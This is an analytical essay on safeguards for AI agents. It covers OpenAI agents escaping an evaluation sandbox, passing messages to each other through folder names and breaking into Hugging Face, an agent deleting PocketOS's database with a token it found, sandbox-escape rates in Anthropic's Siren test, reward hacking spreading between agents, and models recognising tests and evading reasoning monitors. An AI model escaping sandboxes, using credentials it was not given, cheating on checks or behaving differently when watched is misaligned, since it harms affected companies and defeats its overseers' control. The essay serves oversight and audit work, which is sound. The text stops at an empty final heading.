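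The decision on 27 June is the most instructive. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly identified the source. They even found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice, but the staff may have treated the case as they would one involving a human tester. When a security team traces suspicious scanning to an approved internal test, it can usually close the case, because a human tester has permission to scan and generally keeps to the agreed targets. Here the responders had established who was acting and that the test was legitimate, but not that the agents were still doing what the test was for.

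The response on 5 July was much firmer, perhaps because something had visibly broken. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, told the software's developer about the vulnerability and resumed its evaluations within two days. The agents still had the same tasks and obstacles, however, and on 8 July they reached the internet by another route. Fixing the fault was sensible, since a repaired bug usually stays repaired, but it did not stop the agents from looking for other routes. The incident response leaders did not yet appreciate the message board or its significance, although responders had come across it in June.

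By 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about the break-in as a worried customer, and nobody at OpenAI had connected it with the company's own agents. Three days later, the two companies compared credentials. Hugging Face found that it had already replaced two of the credentials on OpenAI's list because its attacker had taken them.

Other developers have found that a log can hold evidence for months before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes a case in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, but the company did not discover the access until August.

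Few offices have conditions like those in OpenAI's hacking test, which included a research model trained to be highly persistent. The incident is more useful as evidence of how an organisation responds, because OpenAI had a monitoring tool, on-call staff and far more knowledge of agents than most companies.

The report also suggests that agents are likely to stray when something blocks them. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of them may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The PocketOS agent was also stuck when it went looking for a token. Refusing an agent access may therefore be less safe than administrators expect.

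### OpenAI's lessons

Some of OpenAI's lessons are traditional. OpenAI reaffirms least privilege and says that no single control should be treated as fully robust. It wants several independent controls for each security objective, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

Based on its newer lessons, OpenAI plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who has the right to pause a run or isolate a system. It is also expanding automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. When a serious alert reaches responders, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

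OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next one. A faster alert would not have been enough on 27 June, when responders already had an alert and investigated it. The 30-minute rule might well have changed the outcome because it makes stopping the default, so responders would have needed evidence that the agents' behaviour was harmless before letting them continue.

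### How often models use what they can reach

PocketOS and OpenAI are single cases, but Anthropic has tested the same tendency over many scenarios. It used sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach, and made them deliberately weak. Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

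These figures appear to come from Siren, a test described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, counts 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a routine task and places something useful, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service, just outside a flawed sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency or tell the agent to search, but they never ask it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside.

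Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios but used what they found there without reasonable justification in only 0.6 to 1.6%. The 3.1% and 3.3% figures lie between these ranges, so they probably count all use of outside material, whether or not the testers thought it justified.

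Which number matters depends on what lies outside. If an agent finds a token that can delete a database but doesn't use it, it has done no damage. But opening a folder of medical records may already be a breach, and in that case a rate of 21 to 32% is much more worrying than one of 3.1%.

The test is good for comparing models because they all had similar opportunities to use outside material. Mythos 5.2 used it about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5 (3.1% compared with 39%). A company that switched from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 could greatly reduce its risk without changing any permissions. A later switch could raise the risk again, and a routine review of accounts and permissions would not reveal either change. Anthropic reportedly has not fully established why its newer models improved, though training on boundaries may have helped.

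The test cannot show how often an agent in an ordinary office would do this. Unlike most office tasks, every scenario contains a temptation and a way to act on it, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Both differences probably make the rates higher than in normal use. But a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. Even a low rate can matter to a company that runs many agents. At a rate of 3.1%, agents that met 1,000 situations just like those in the test would use outside material about 31 times.

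### Narrow permissions

A token that could only add and remove domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because Railway would have refused the request no matter why the agent made it. Narrow permissions are valuable because they work even if nobody predicts or understands the agent's behaviour.

One limit of permissions is that some agents need dangerous ones to do their jobs. An agent that clears out old databases must be able to delete databases, and no list of permissions can ensure that it picks the right one. The company can restrict the agent to certain databases, but it still depends on the agent to choose correctly among them.

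A permission may also have uses that nobody considered. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, but within days agents were leaving each other messages in folder names. Permission to create folders looks harmless, and it would have been harmless if a fixed program had held it.

An agent that is refused access may look for another route, so it also helps to tell the agent what to do when this happens. In Siren, Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits in the agent's instructions and told it to stop and report if it lacked a permission. This reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96%. The measure is easy to add and clearly worthwhile, but it works only if the model follows the instruction, and the PocketOS agent did not follow the instructions it had.

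### Short-lived credentials

A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a forgotten copy soon becomes useless. The token at PocketOS lay in a file unrelated to the agent's task. If it had expired when somebody finished setting up the domains, the agent could not have used it. The same measure would have helped Hugging Face, whose users had accidentally exposed credentials on the internet that OpenAI's agents then used. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials in one public dataset.

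Expiry gives much less protection when a credential is still in use. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a fifteen-minute token would have left time for a hundred such deletions. Expiry also fails if an agent can obtain new credentials at any time, as OpenAI's agents eventually could.

### Forced confirmation

Railway could have required a person to approve deleting a live database. This would probably have saved PocketOS, because Crane or a colleague would have received a request to delete everything while the agent was supposed to be working in staging. The request has to reach the person through a channel the agent does not control, such as an app on a phone. If the safeguard only asks the user to type the database's name, the agent can type it.

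Because frequent requests tire approvers, companies do better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, and not for actions like creating a folder. An agent can still do harm through a long series of steps that each look minor. A person's approval also depends on what that person understands. On 27 June, the question of whether to let OpenAI's agents continue reached human staff, who let the agents continue.

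AI developers now use software to check many of the actions that people have no time to read. Anthropic's auto mode checks whether an agent's commands fit what the user wants before they run. OpenAI's auto-review sends actions that need extra permissions to a second model, which can block them or ask the user. These checks address purpose, which ordinary access control leaves out. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

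When Anthropic combined auto mode with the sandbox instructions and a tool for reporting weaknesses, unjustified use of outside material fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. These results are encouraging, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to tune auto mode, so it may work less well in situations that Siren does not include. A reviewing model can also misjudge purpose: it might accept the argument that a particular deletion fixes the mismatch, whereas a domain-only token refuses every deletion. It makes sense to add such a reviewer but keep permissions narrow.

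### Separate backups

A single request could delete both PocketOS's database and its backups, so the backups protected against a failed disk but not against the agent. A copy kept with another provider, protected by a credential the agent could not read, would have survived. PocketOS would have lost whatever its customers had entered since the last copy, but could have restored the rest without waiting two days.

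This safeguard is less elegant than the others because it prevents nothing, but it works equally well against a bug, a thief, a careless employee and an agent, even if nobody foresaw the cause. Staff can also test it fairly easily by restoring the copy.

Backups help only when the harm is lost or damaged data. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and restoring a backup would not make that code private again.

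## Company accounts: one test of an automated control

A backup cannot correct a company's accounts if it already contains the false entries. Companies therefore use controls to try to catch false entries early. Investors cannot see how well these controls work, so they depend on an outside auditor to test them. In the US, an auditor who examines a public company's controls follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audit firms. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are gaps that leave a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the published accounts.

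An audit team cannot repeat every test each year, so it needs rules about where it can safely do less. One rule, for automated controls, depends on software behaving the same way every time.

### Testing a program once

Suppose an accounts program compares each invoice with its purchase order and blocks the payment if they differ by more than $100. The auditor enters the builder's $48,000 invoice against an order for $45,000, and the program blocks the payment. It will do the same with that pair next year, however busy the office is, whereas a clerk comparing them by eye might notice the difference one day and miss it another.

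Paragraphs B28 to B33 of the standard describe a method called benchmarking, which is based on this difference. The PCAOB reasons that entirely automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". The auditor tests such a control once to set a baseline. In later years, after verifying that the control has not changed, the auditor may conclude, without repeating the test, that it still works.

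Benchmarking requires the company to have effective general controls over who can change its programs, who can use them and how its computers run, and the auditor must keep testing these. It suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program and that rarely changes. It also helps if the company has a reliable report of compilation dates, which show when engineers last built each program from its code. An old date is evidence that nobody has altered the program since.

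A program also depends on the data it uses. A program that calculates interest will go wrong if somebody corrupts its table of rates. The PCAOB also describes a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts. This control stops working when credits appear in the file, even though the code has not changed. For reasons like these, the auditor has to set a new baseline from time to time.

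These are sensible rules for ordinary software. Elsewhere in the standard, the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, so the auditor needs less evidence that it works. When a person performs the control, the auditor checks whether that person has the authority and competence to do it.

An AI agent that matches invoices is not a manual control, since no person performs it, but it also differs from a conventional automated control because it may treat two identical invoices differently. A company could easily list it as automated by mistake, and an auditor might then test it once and rely on it for years.

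### An agent that deviates 1% of the time

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices a year and, in a random 1% of them, removes a mismatch by editing the purchase order without permission. It will pass a single test 99% of the time and 25 tests in a row about 78% of the time (0.99^25). An auditor who ran 25 tests would therefore probably get a clean result, even though the agent deviates about 100 times a year. The auditor would need around 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a deviation.

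A 1% error rate is much easier to detect in an ordinary program. The program probably mishandles the same kind of invoice every time, such as those in a foreign currency, so one test with a foreign-currency invoice would reveal the fault. Auditors of ordinary software can therefore concentrate on testing each kind of transaction. With an agent, a correct result on one foreign-currency invoice is only weak evidence that the next will be handled correctly.

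The deviations may not be random either. The agents at PocketOS and OpenAI deviated when something blocked them. Suppose 2% of invoices contain a mismatch that the agent cannot resolve honestly, and it deviates in half of those cases. The overall rate is still 1%, but an auditor who tested only straightforward invoices would never see a deviation, while one who tested 25 invoices with mismatches almost certainly would. Choosing the right cases would help an auditor far more than testing a larger sample.

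A 1% deviation rate is not necessarily a material weakness. Clerks make mistakes too, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. A hundred wrong entries of $50 would hardly matter to investors, but a hundred of $48,000 would add up to $4.8 million. However, auditors retest clerks' work in later years instead of benchmarking it, and they vary the timing so that staff cannot predict the tests. An agent needs at least the same testing.

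### When the supplier changes the model

The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software, for example when the supplier does not let customers modify the code. A company that uses an AI model that runs on the supplier's computers cannot modify the model either, but the supplier can replace it at any time. If it did, the company's own program, which sends invoices to the model, would keep its old compilation date, and an auditor who relied on that date would wrongly conclude that the control had not changed.

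A new model can behave very differently from the old one, as Anthropic's sandbox tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 showed. A baseline from the old model would not reveal the change.

The standard has separate provisions for outside suppliers whose services form part of a company's accounting system. The auditor can use a report by the supplier's auditor. If much time has passed since that report, the auditor must ask the company's managers whether the supplier has changed its controls. But the managers may not know, because a supplier may not announce every update.

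Some suppliers let customers keep a fixed version of a model, which is worth doing because it nearly meets the condition that the control has not changed. But the agent's output can still vary from one invoice to the next, and its behaviour can depend on whatever else it reads.

### Two approvers who miss the same entries

Segregation of duties guards against honest mistakes as well as fraud, because a clerk's error has to get past a second person. This works only if the two people overlook different things.

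Suppose each of two approvers misses 5% of bad entries. If their misses are independent, both miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so two or three of every 1,000 bad entries get through.

Now suppose their misses are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one approver's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same entries. If each misses a share *p* of bad entries and the correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, this is:

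0.05 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.026

About 26 bad entries in 1,000 now get through, ten times as many as before. Every payment at the company still gets two approvals, but the second approver misses just over half of the bad entries that the first one missed.

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, but even 0.1 would nearly triple the number that get through. Two copies of one model have the same training and may well accept the same forged delivery note. Human approvers are not fully independent either, since a manager who trusts a clerk may barely look at the clerk's entries.

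A company can measure this by putting 1,000 known bad entries through both approvers in a test system and counting how many both miss. If the count is close to 26 when it should be two or three, the company could replace one approver with a model from another supplier, an ordinary program or a person. It should then repeat the test, because models from different suppliers may still miss the same entries.

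### How one accepted cheat spreads

Correlation can also arise because agents read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the design and planned analysis before running them.

Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed, or reported the problem, while a cheating agent might write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer to pass it, which is a form of reward hacking.

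In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. The record usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests, even if the agent that wrote it had cheated. The table gives the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in the first 14 experiments. The rows come from several experiments with different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little.

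| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence explaining that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
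| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The second row shows that cheating can begin without an example. Vaid traced this cheating to the sentence about acceptance. Of the agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who worked in a team with an empty record and no such sentence.

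Results for the other models varied widely. Seeing one accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that agents may treat the accepted label as permission. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it accepted, and their written reasoning often mentioned the acceptance. Measurements inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, also supported this explanation, but less clearly. The second is that the record shows agents a method that works. This probably matters too, because most agents copied a cheat even when an automatic label marked it as rejected.

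The habit lasted less reliably than it spread. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the controlled experiments, because most of the cheating neighbours were not planted. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed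 the rule.

Warnings helped most when they came early. When the honest agents in a network posted warnings, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In small teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after a second. But the warning had to appear in the team chat, since a note from an honest agent in the record itself made almost no difference.

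The AI reviewer is encouraging for segregation of duties. It was the same model as the workers but approved only one of 172 cheats, so two copies of a model do not always share a blind spot. But code written to fool a test may be easier to spot than a plausible false invoice. Also, 59 of the 172 workers who saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves, and even a reviewer with a constant error rate lets more through as attempts increase. If it misses 5% of bad entries, it lets through five out of 100, and 50 out of 1,000.

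### From programming to bookkeeping

Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, but accounts departments have a similar shared record in the ledger, which lists everything the company has posted. An agent unsure how to handle an invoice may look at how a similar one was processed.

Suppose the builder's invoice is $3,000 more than the purchase order. An honest agent leaves it blocked and asks a manager. Another agent records the $3,000 as a separate delivery charge so the rest matches, and the system posts both entries. The next agent with a mismatch now has a successful example to follow. The company may also have told its agents that the system posts any entry that passes the match, which closely resembles the sentence that triggered cheating in Vaid's experiments.

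Something similar has happened in mathematics. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining its symbols, a change the automatic checker did not detect. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false proofs while looking for good techniques.

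Still, nobody should expect 94% of accounting agents to cheat, because every task in Vaid's experiments contained a test that honest work could not pass, whereas most invoices match their orders. A model may also treat a false ledger entry as more serious than a trick in a coding exercise, although many models in *I must delete the evidence* helped to conceal fraud. The choice of model also matters a great deal, as Claude Opus 5.5's results showed.

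The result most likely to carry over is that how an agent behaves alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. An auditor who tested one GPT-5.6 Luna agent by itself would have found a 7% cheating rate and missed the 94% rate in a team. The model was the same in both situations, so even a perfect check for changes to it would have found nothing. A false entry in the ledger can also spoil an agent that learns from it, just as a corrupted rate table can spoil the interest program in the PCAOB's example.

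Ordinary bookkeeping makes this harder to fix. Accountants usually correct a wrong entry by adding another that reverses it, leaving the original in place to preserve the audit trail. In Vaid's experiment, a note about a reversal reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. A company could keep reversed entries for its auditors but hide them from its agents. This seems sensible, but Vaid leaves the question of whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread to future research.

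### COSO's guidance

Most companies evaluate their financial controls with a framework from COSO, a body that five US accounting and auditing associations sponsor. In February 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), which explains how to apply the framework to generative AI, including agents. It tells companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs checking. It also contrasts these models with older office automation that follows fixed rules, and warns that models and their settings can change "sometimes without visible notice".

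Its most useful idea for auditors is a definition of reliance. If an AI system matches ledger entries to supporting documents, for example, and a manager approves them after looking only at its output, the company is relying on the AI. The company must then document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If staff redo some of the matching themselves and record their review, the company is not relying on the AI in this sense and may need less evidence.

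This would help with the supplier problem, because an auditor who compared the model version on record in March with the one in October would see that an old baseline no longer applied. In one of the guidance's examples, a legal team uses AI to find clauses in contracts, and a supplier's update makes the results worse. The team notices the decline through quarterly monitoring and restores the old version within 24 hours. A quarterly check is still slow for an agent that posts entries all day, so a payments team should test a new version before using it.

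Emett recommends segregating duties so that whoever can change an AI system's settings does not also approve its output. This stops an employee from loosening the matching rules and then approving the results. It offers much less protection against an agent that finds a manager's saved login. The guidance also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, but it does not explain how a company can tell whether two models are independent. The test with known bad entries would give companies a way to check.

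The guidance is less convincing about tolerances. It suggests that companies may come to judge an AI system against several limits, such as those on errors, bias and data leakage, instead of a single pass or fail. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but none of the guidance's examples covers concealment. An agent that picks the wrong expense category in 1% of entries is very different from one that conceals mismatches in 1% of entries, but the limit on errors alone would treat them alike. A company should investigate any concealment, however rare, because other agents may copy it.

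COSO's paper is also voluntary. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* notes that the paper is neither a formal control framework nor an update to the existing 2013 framework. A company can ignore the paper without breaking any rule, although its auditor may ask what it did instead.

### The SEC and the PCAOB

US regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" on 3 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" appears to be the regulators' current term for AI. According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), the statement's main point is that managers remain responsible for accurate accounts and effective controls, and cannot pass that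 responsibility to a technology supplier.

This gives managers good reason to demand notice of model updates, because they will have to answer for the errors an update causes. It does not specify how much testing is enough. Michal Dusza, an SEC deputy chief accountant, said in June that detailed rules would be hard to write while the technology changes so quickly. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting* reports that existing guidance, including COSO's framework, is meant to help in the meantime.

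Amendments to AS 2201 take effect on 15 December 2026 but do not change the benchmarking paragraphs. The PCAOB's November 2026 agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists no project to revise them. It includes research on how companies and auditors use new technology. PCAOB staff also plan guidance for auditors on companies' use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting. A separate fraud project may consider developments in technology, but staff are still reviewing comments and planning the work.

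Paragraphs B28 to B33 therefore still apply as written. An auditor who reads their conditions carefully should already refuse to benchmark an agent, because its decisions do not come from a stable, defined program. But the standard does not mention agents, and it generally treats automated controls as lower risk, so an auditor could test an agent too little. The planned guidance could settle this by stating that a control is not entirely automated under B28 if an AI model determines the outcome.

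Auditors could still benchmark the ordinary programs around an agent. If a fixed program compares every invoice with the purchase order and the agent cannot edit either document, one test of the $100 limit remains good evidence for years. That test shows that the program blocks a mismatch, but the auditor also needs to look for false entries that would pass, such as the builder's $3,000 recorded as a delivery charge. An agent whose honest entry is blocked may find such entries before the auditor does.

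## Product approval: behaviour under test taken as behaviour in use

A regulator that approves a new product may examine it thoroughly only once, before it goes on sale, whereas an auditor returns to the same company every year and repeats many of the tests. The regulator relies on tests of a few samples under set conditions to infer how the product will behave for everyone who uses it.

Inferring how a product will behave in use from how samples behave under test works if the samples resemble the products on sale and behave in the test as they would in use. Most products meet the second condition without anybody having to think about it. A kettle that switches off when water boils in a laboratory will do the same in a kitchen, because nothing inside it depends on which room it is in.

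If every manufacturer follows the same test procedure, regulators can compare products fairly and recheck a doubtful result. But software can easily recognise a procedure that never varies.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Manufacturers that sell cars in the US must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the cars meet emission standards. Every vehicle needs a certificate of conformity from the agency, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In the laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust.

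Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars that behaved differently on the road than in emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected a test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the standard. Such software is known as a defeat device and is prohibited under US law. On 18 September 2015, EPA sent the company a notice of violation covering four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, or roughly 482,000 cars according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*.

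The software recognised the test without special equipment. According to the notice, it used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers follows the official speed schedule closely while its steering wheel hardly moves, which almost never happens on a road.

Officials could not have found the excess emissions by repeating the laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University found them by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving the cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but follow-up tests in California showed little improvement. The company admitted to the defeat device only after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without a proper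 explanation.

The EPA then added checks for defeat devices to its own testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. This makes sense, because testing on a different driving schedule will probably expose software that recognises only one.

People wrote Volkswagen's software to cheat on emissions tests, and it did exactly what they wanted, so this was delegated misconduct. US courts later sent an engineer and a manager to prison. The case is good evidence that a predictable test can miss a very large difference between behaviour under test and behaviour in use, though it is not evidence that AI models behave this way.

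### Models that recognise a test

AI developers test their models before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Companies that buy the models rely on these results much as drivers rely on an emissions certificate.

Some models can recognise, or suspect, that someone is testing them. This is called evaluation awareness, and nobody has to program it. A model learns from large amounts of text, some of it about AI tests, and then practises on scored, staged tasks. Along the way, it may learn the signs of a staged task, such as an email that happens to contain a password and a motive for using it.

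In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one researcher attributes the ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to recognise when it is being tested mostly to the stage of training that teaches a model to behave well. The researcher thinks an earlier model acquired this awareness from training meant to improve its abilities. If that is right, developers cannot remove evaluation awareness by removing a single part of training.

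Anthropic used interpretability tools to measure whether Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. These tools read a model's internal activity and can detect a suspicion that the model never writes down. An investigator reviewed the record of each staged audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The pseudonymous blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures from the system card and finds its wording confusing. The figures describe staged audits, so they do not show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary work.

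Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often produced text saying that it might be in a test. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The same caution applies to the model's low sandbox figures, which also came from staged scenarios.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays from OpenAI's system card that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This evasion makes the problem worse, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it suspects a test.

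Volkswagen's engineers could have listed every cue their software used to detect a test, but no engineer wrote such a list for Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A tester who removes one giveaway therefore cannot be sure the model does not rely on another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

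A model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. Many drivers who stop at a red light during a driving test would also stop without an examiner in the car. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same whether or not they are being tested, and allows them to say when they suspect a test.

Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide evidence for this reply. Researchers found internal patterns linked to recognising a test and suppressed them as the model ran, a technique called activation steering. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained some, but not all, of the model's improvement over them.

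So some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The researcher in the FAR.AI discussion describes a similar result from another experiment, in which covert behaviour increased after the experimenters removed a model's reasoning about being tested. OpenAI also accepts that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

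A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real work. If it mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise, it may attack the server because it assumes nobody will be harmed. A test could therefore overstate the danger of a model that recognises real work correctly, or understate the danger of one that does not.

The reply is right that awareness alone does not prove misconduct, and the 43% is not a rate of cheating. But a regulator needs to know how far, and in which direction, behaviour in use differs from behaviour under test. A portable instrument measured this for Volkswagen's cars. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of the difference for Mythos 5.2. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is reassuring about Sonnet 4.5, but that model is more than a year old, and suppressing the patterns researchers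 have found may leave others in place.

More realistic tests would help. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios by hand in Petri, its automated testing tool, and added a classifier that checks realism. In tests on ten models, both measures reduced evaluation awareness but did not eliminate it. Later models may also recognise the new scenarios as tests, even if current ones do not.

Monitoring a model at work is the equivalent of testing a car's emissions on the road. It is harder than measuring exhaust because misconduct is harder to define than nitrogen oxides. For example, a monitor has to judge whether deleting a file was part of the job.

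### The Utah acne pilot

Regulators can avoid part of the problem by testing a product on real users from the start. Utah is doing this with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The company, Nolla Health, began the pilot on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, shown in the table. The table's last column is a calculation and not part of the pilot's rules.

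| Patients | What physicians do | Highest plausible error rate at the end of the stage, if they have found no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Review every decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After 500 | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Bruce uses the word "approves", but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) expressly does not endorse or approve the company's AI. It grants the company twelve months of relief from particular state rules. In practice the staged review serves as the approval test, and it involves real patients. There is no laboratory version of the product that the AI could recognise as a test. The stages differ in how closely people monitor the AI.

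### What an error-free run proves

OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Within a single setting, testers can calculate how strongly the absence of failures supports a claim of reliability.

Suppose the AI has the same chance *p* of making an error with each patient. The chance of *n* patients in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible error rate, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound, is the value of *p* that makes such a run only 5% likely:

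*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 patients this gives 2.95%, and for 500 patients 0.6%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of patients.

A clean run of 100 is therefore decent evidence against an error rate of 5%, but much weaker evidence against 2%. An AI that makes errors with 2% of patients would still get through the first 100 without one about 13% of the time. A rate of 3% is still plausible when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, and it would mean about 12 errors among the next 400 patients. Physicians would review those cases too, but only after the patient had the prescription.

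Ruling out rare errors takes a far longer pilot, with about 3,000 patients and no errors, to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.1%. These are best-case results, since a single error among the first 100 patients would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

The calculation also assumes that the AI's behaviour stays the same. As with an auditor's baseline, the count should restart whenever Nolla replaces the underlying model. The AI's behaviour could also change if it could tell that physicians had stopped checking every case. Nothing suggests that Nolla's AI does this, and the company can make it less likely by keeping the patient's number and the stage of the pilot out of everything the AI reads.

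The 3% upper bound also holds only if later patients resemble earlier ones. Suppose five of the first 100 have rosacea, a skin condition that can look like acne, and the AI handles all five correctly. With only five cases, the upper bound on the error rate for patients with rosacea is 45%. If an advertising campaign later brings in many more patients with rosacea, the 3% figure will no longer be a reliable bound on the pilot's error rate.

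Finally, reviewers have to be able to see the errors. A physician who reviews the same photographs and answers that the AI used may make the same mistake. If physicians notice only half of the errors, 100 reviews in which they find none put the upper bound on the error rate at about 6% instead of 3%.

### Evidence from prescription renewals

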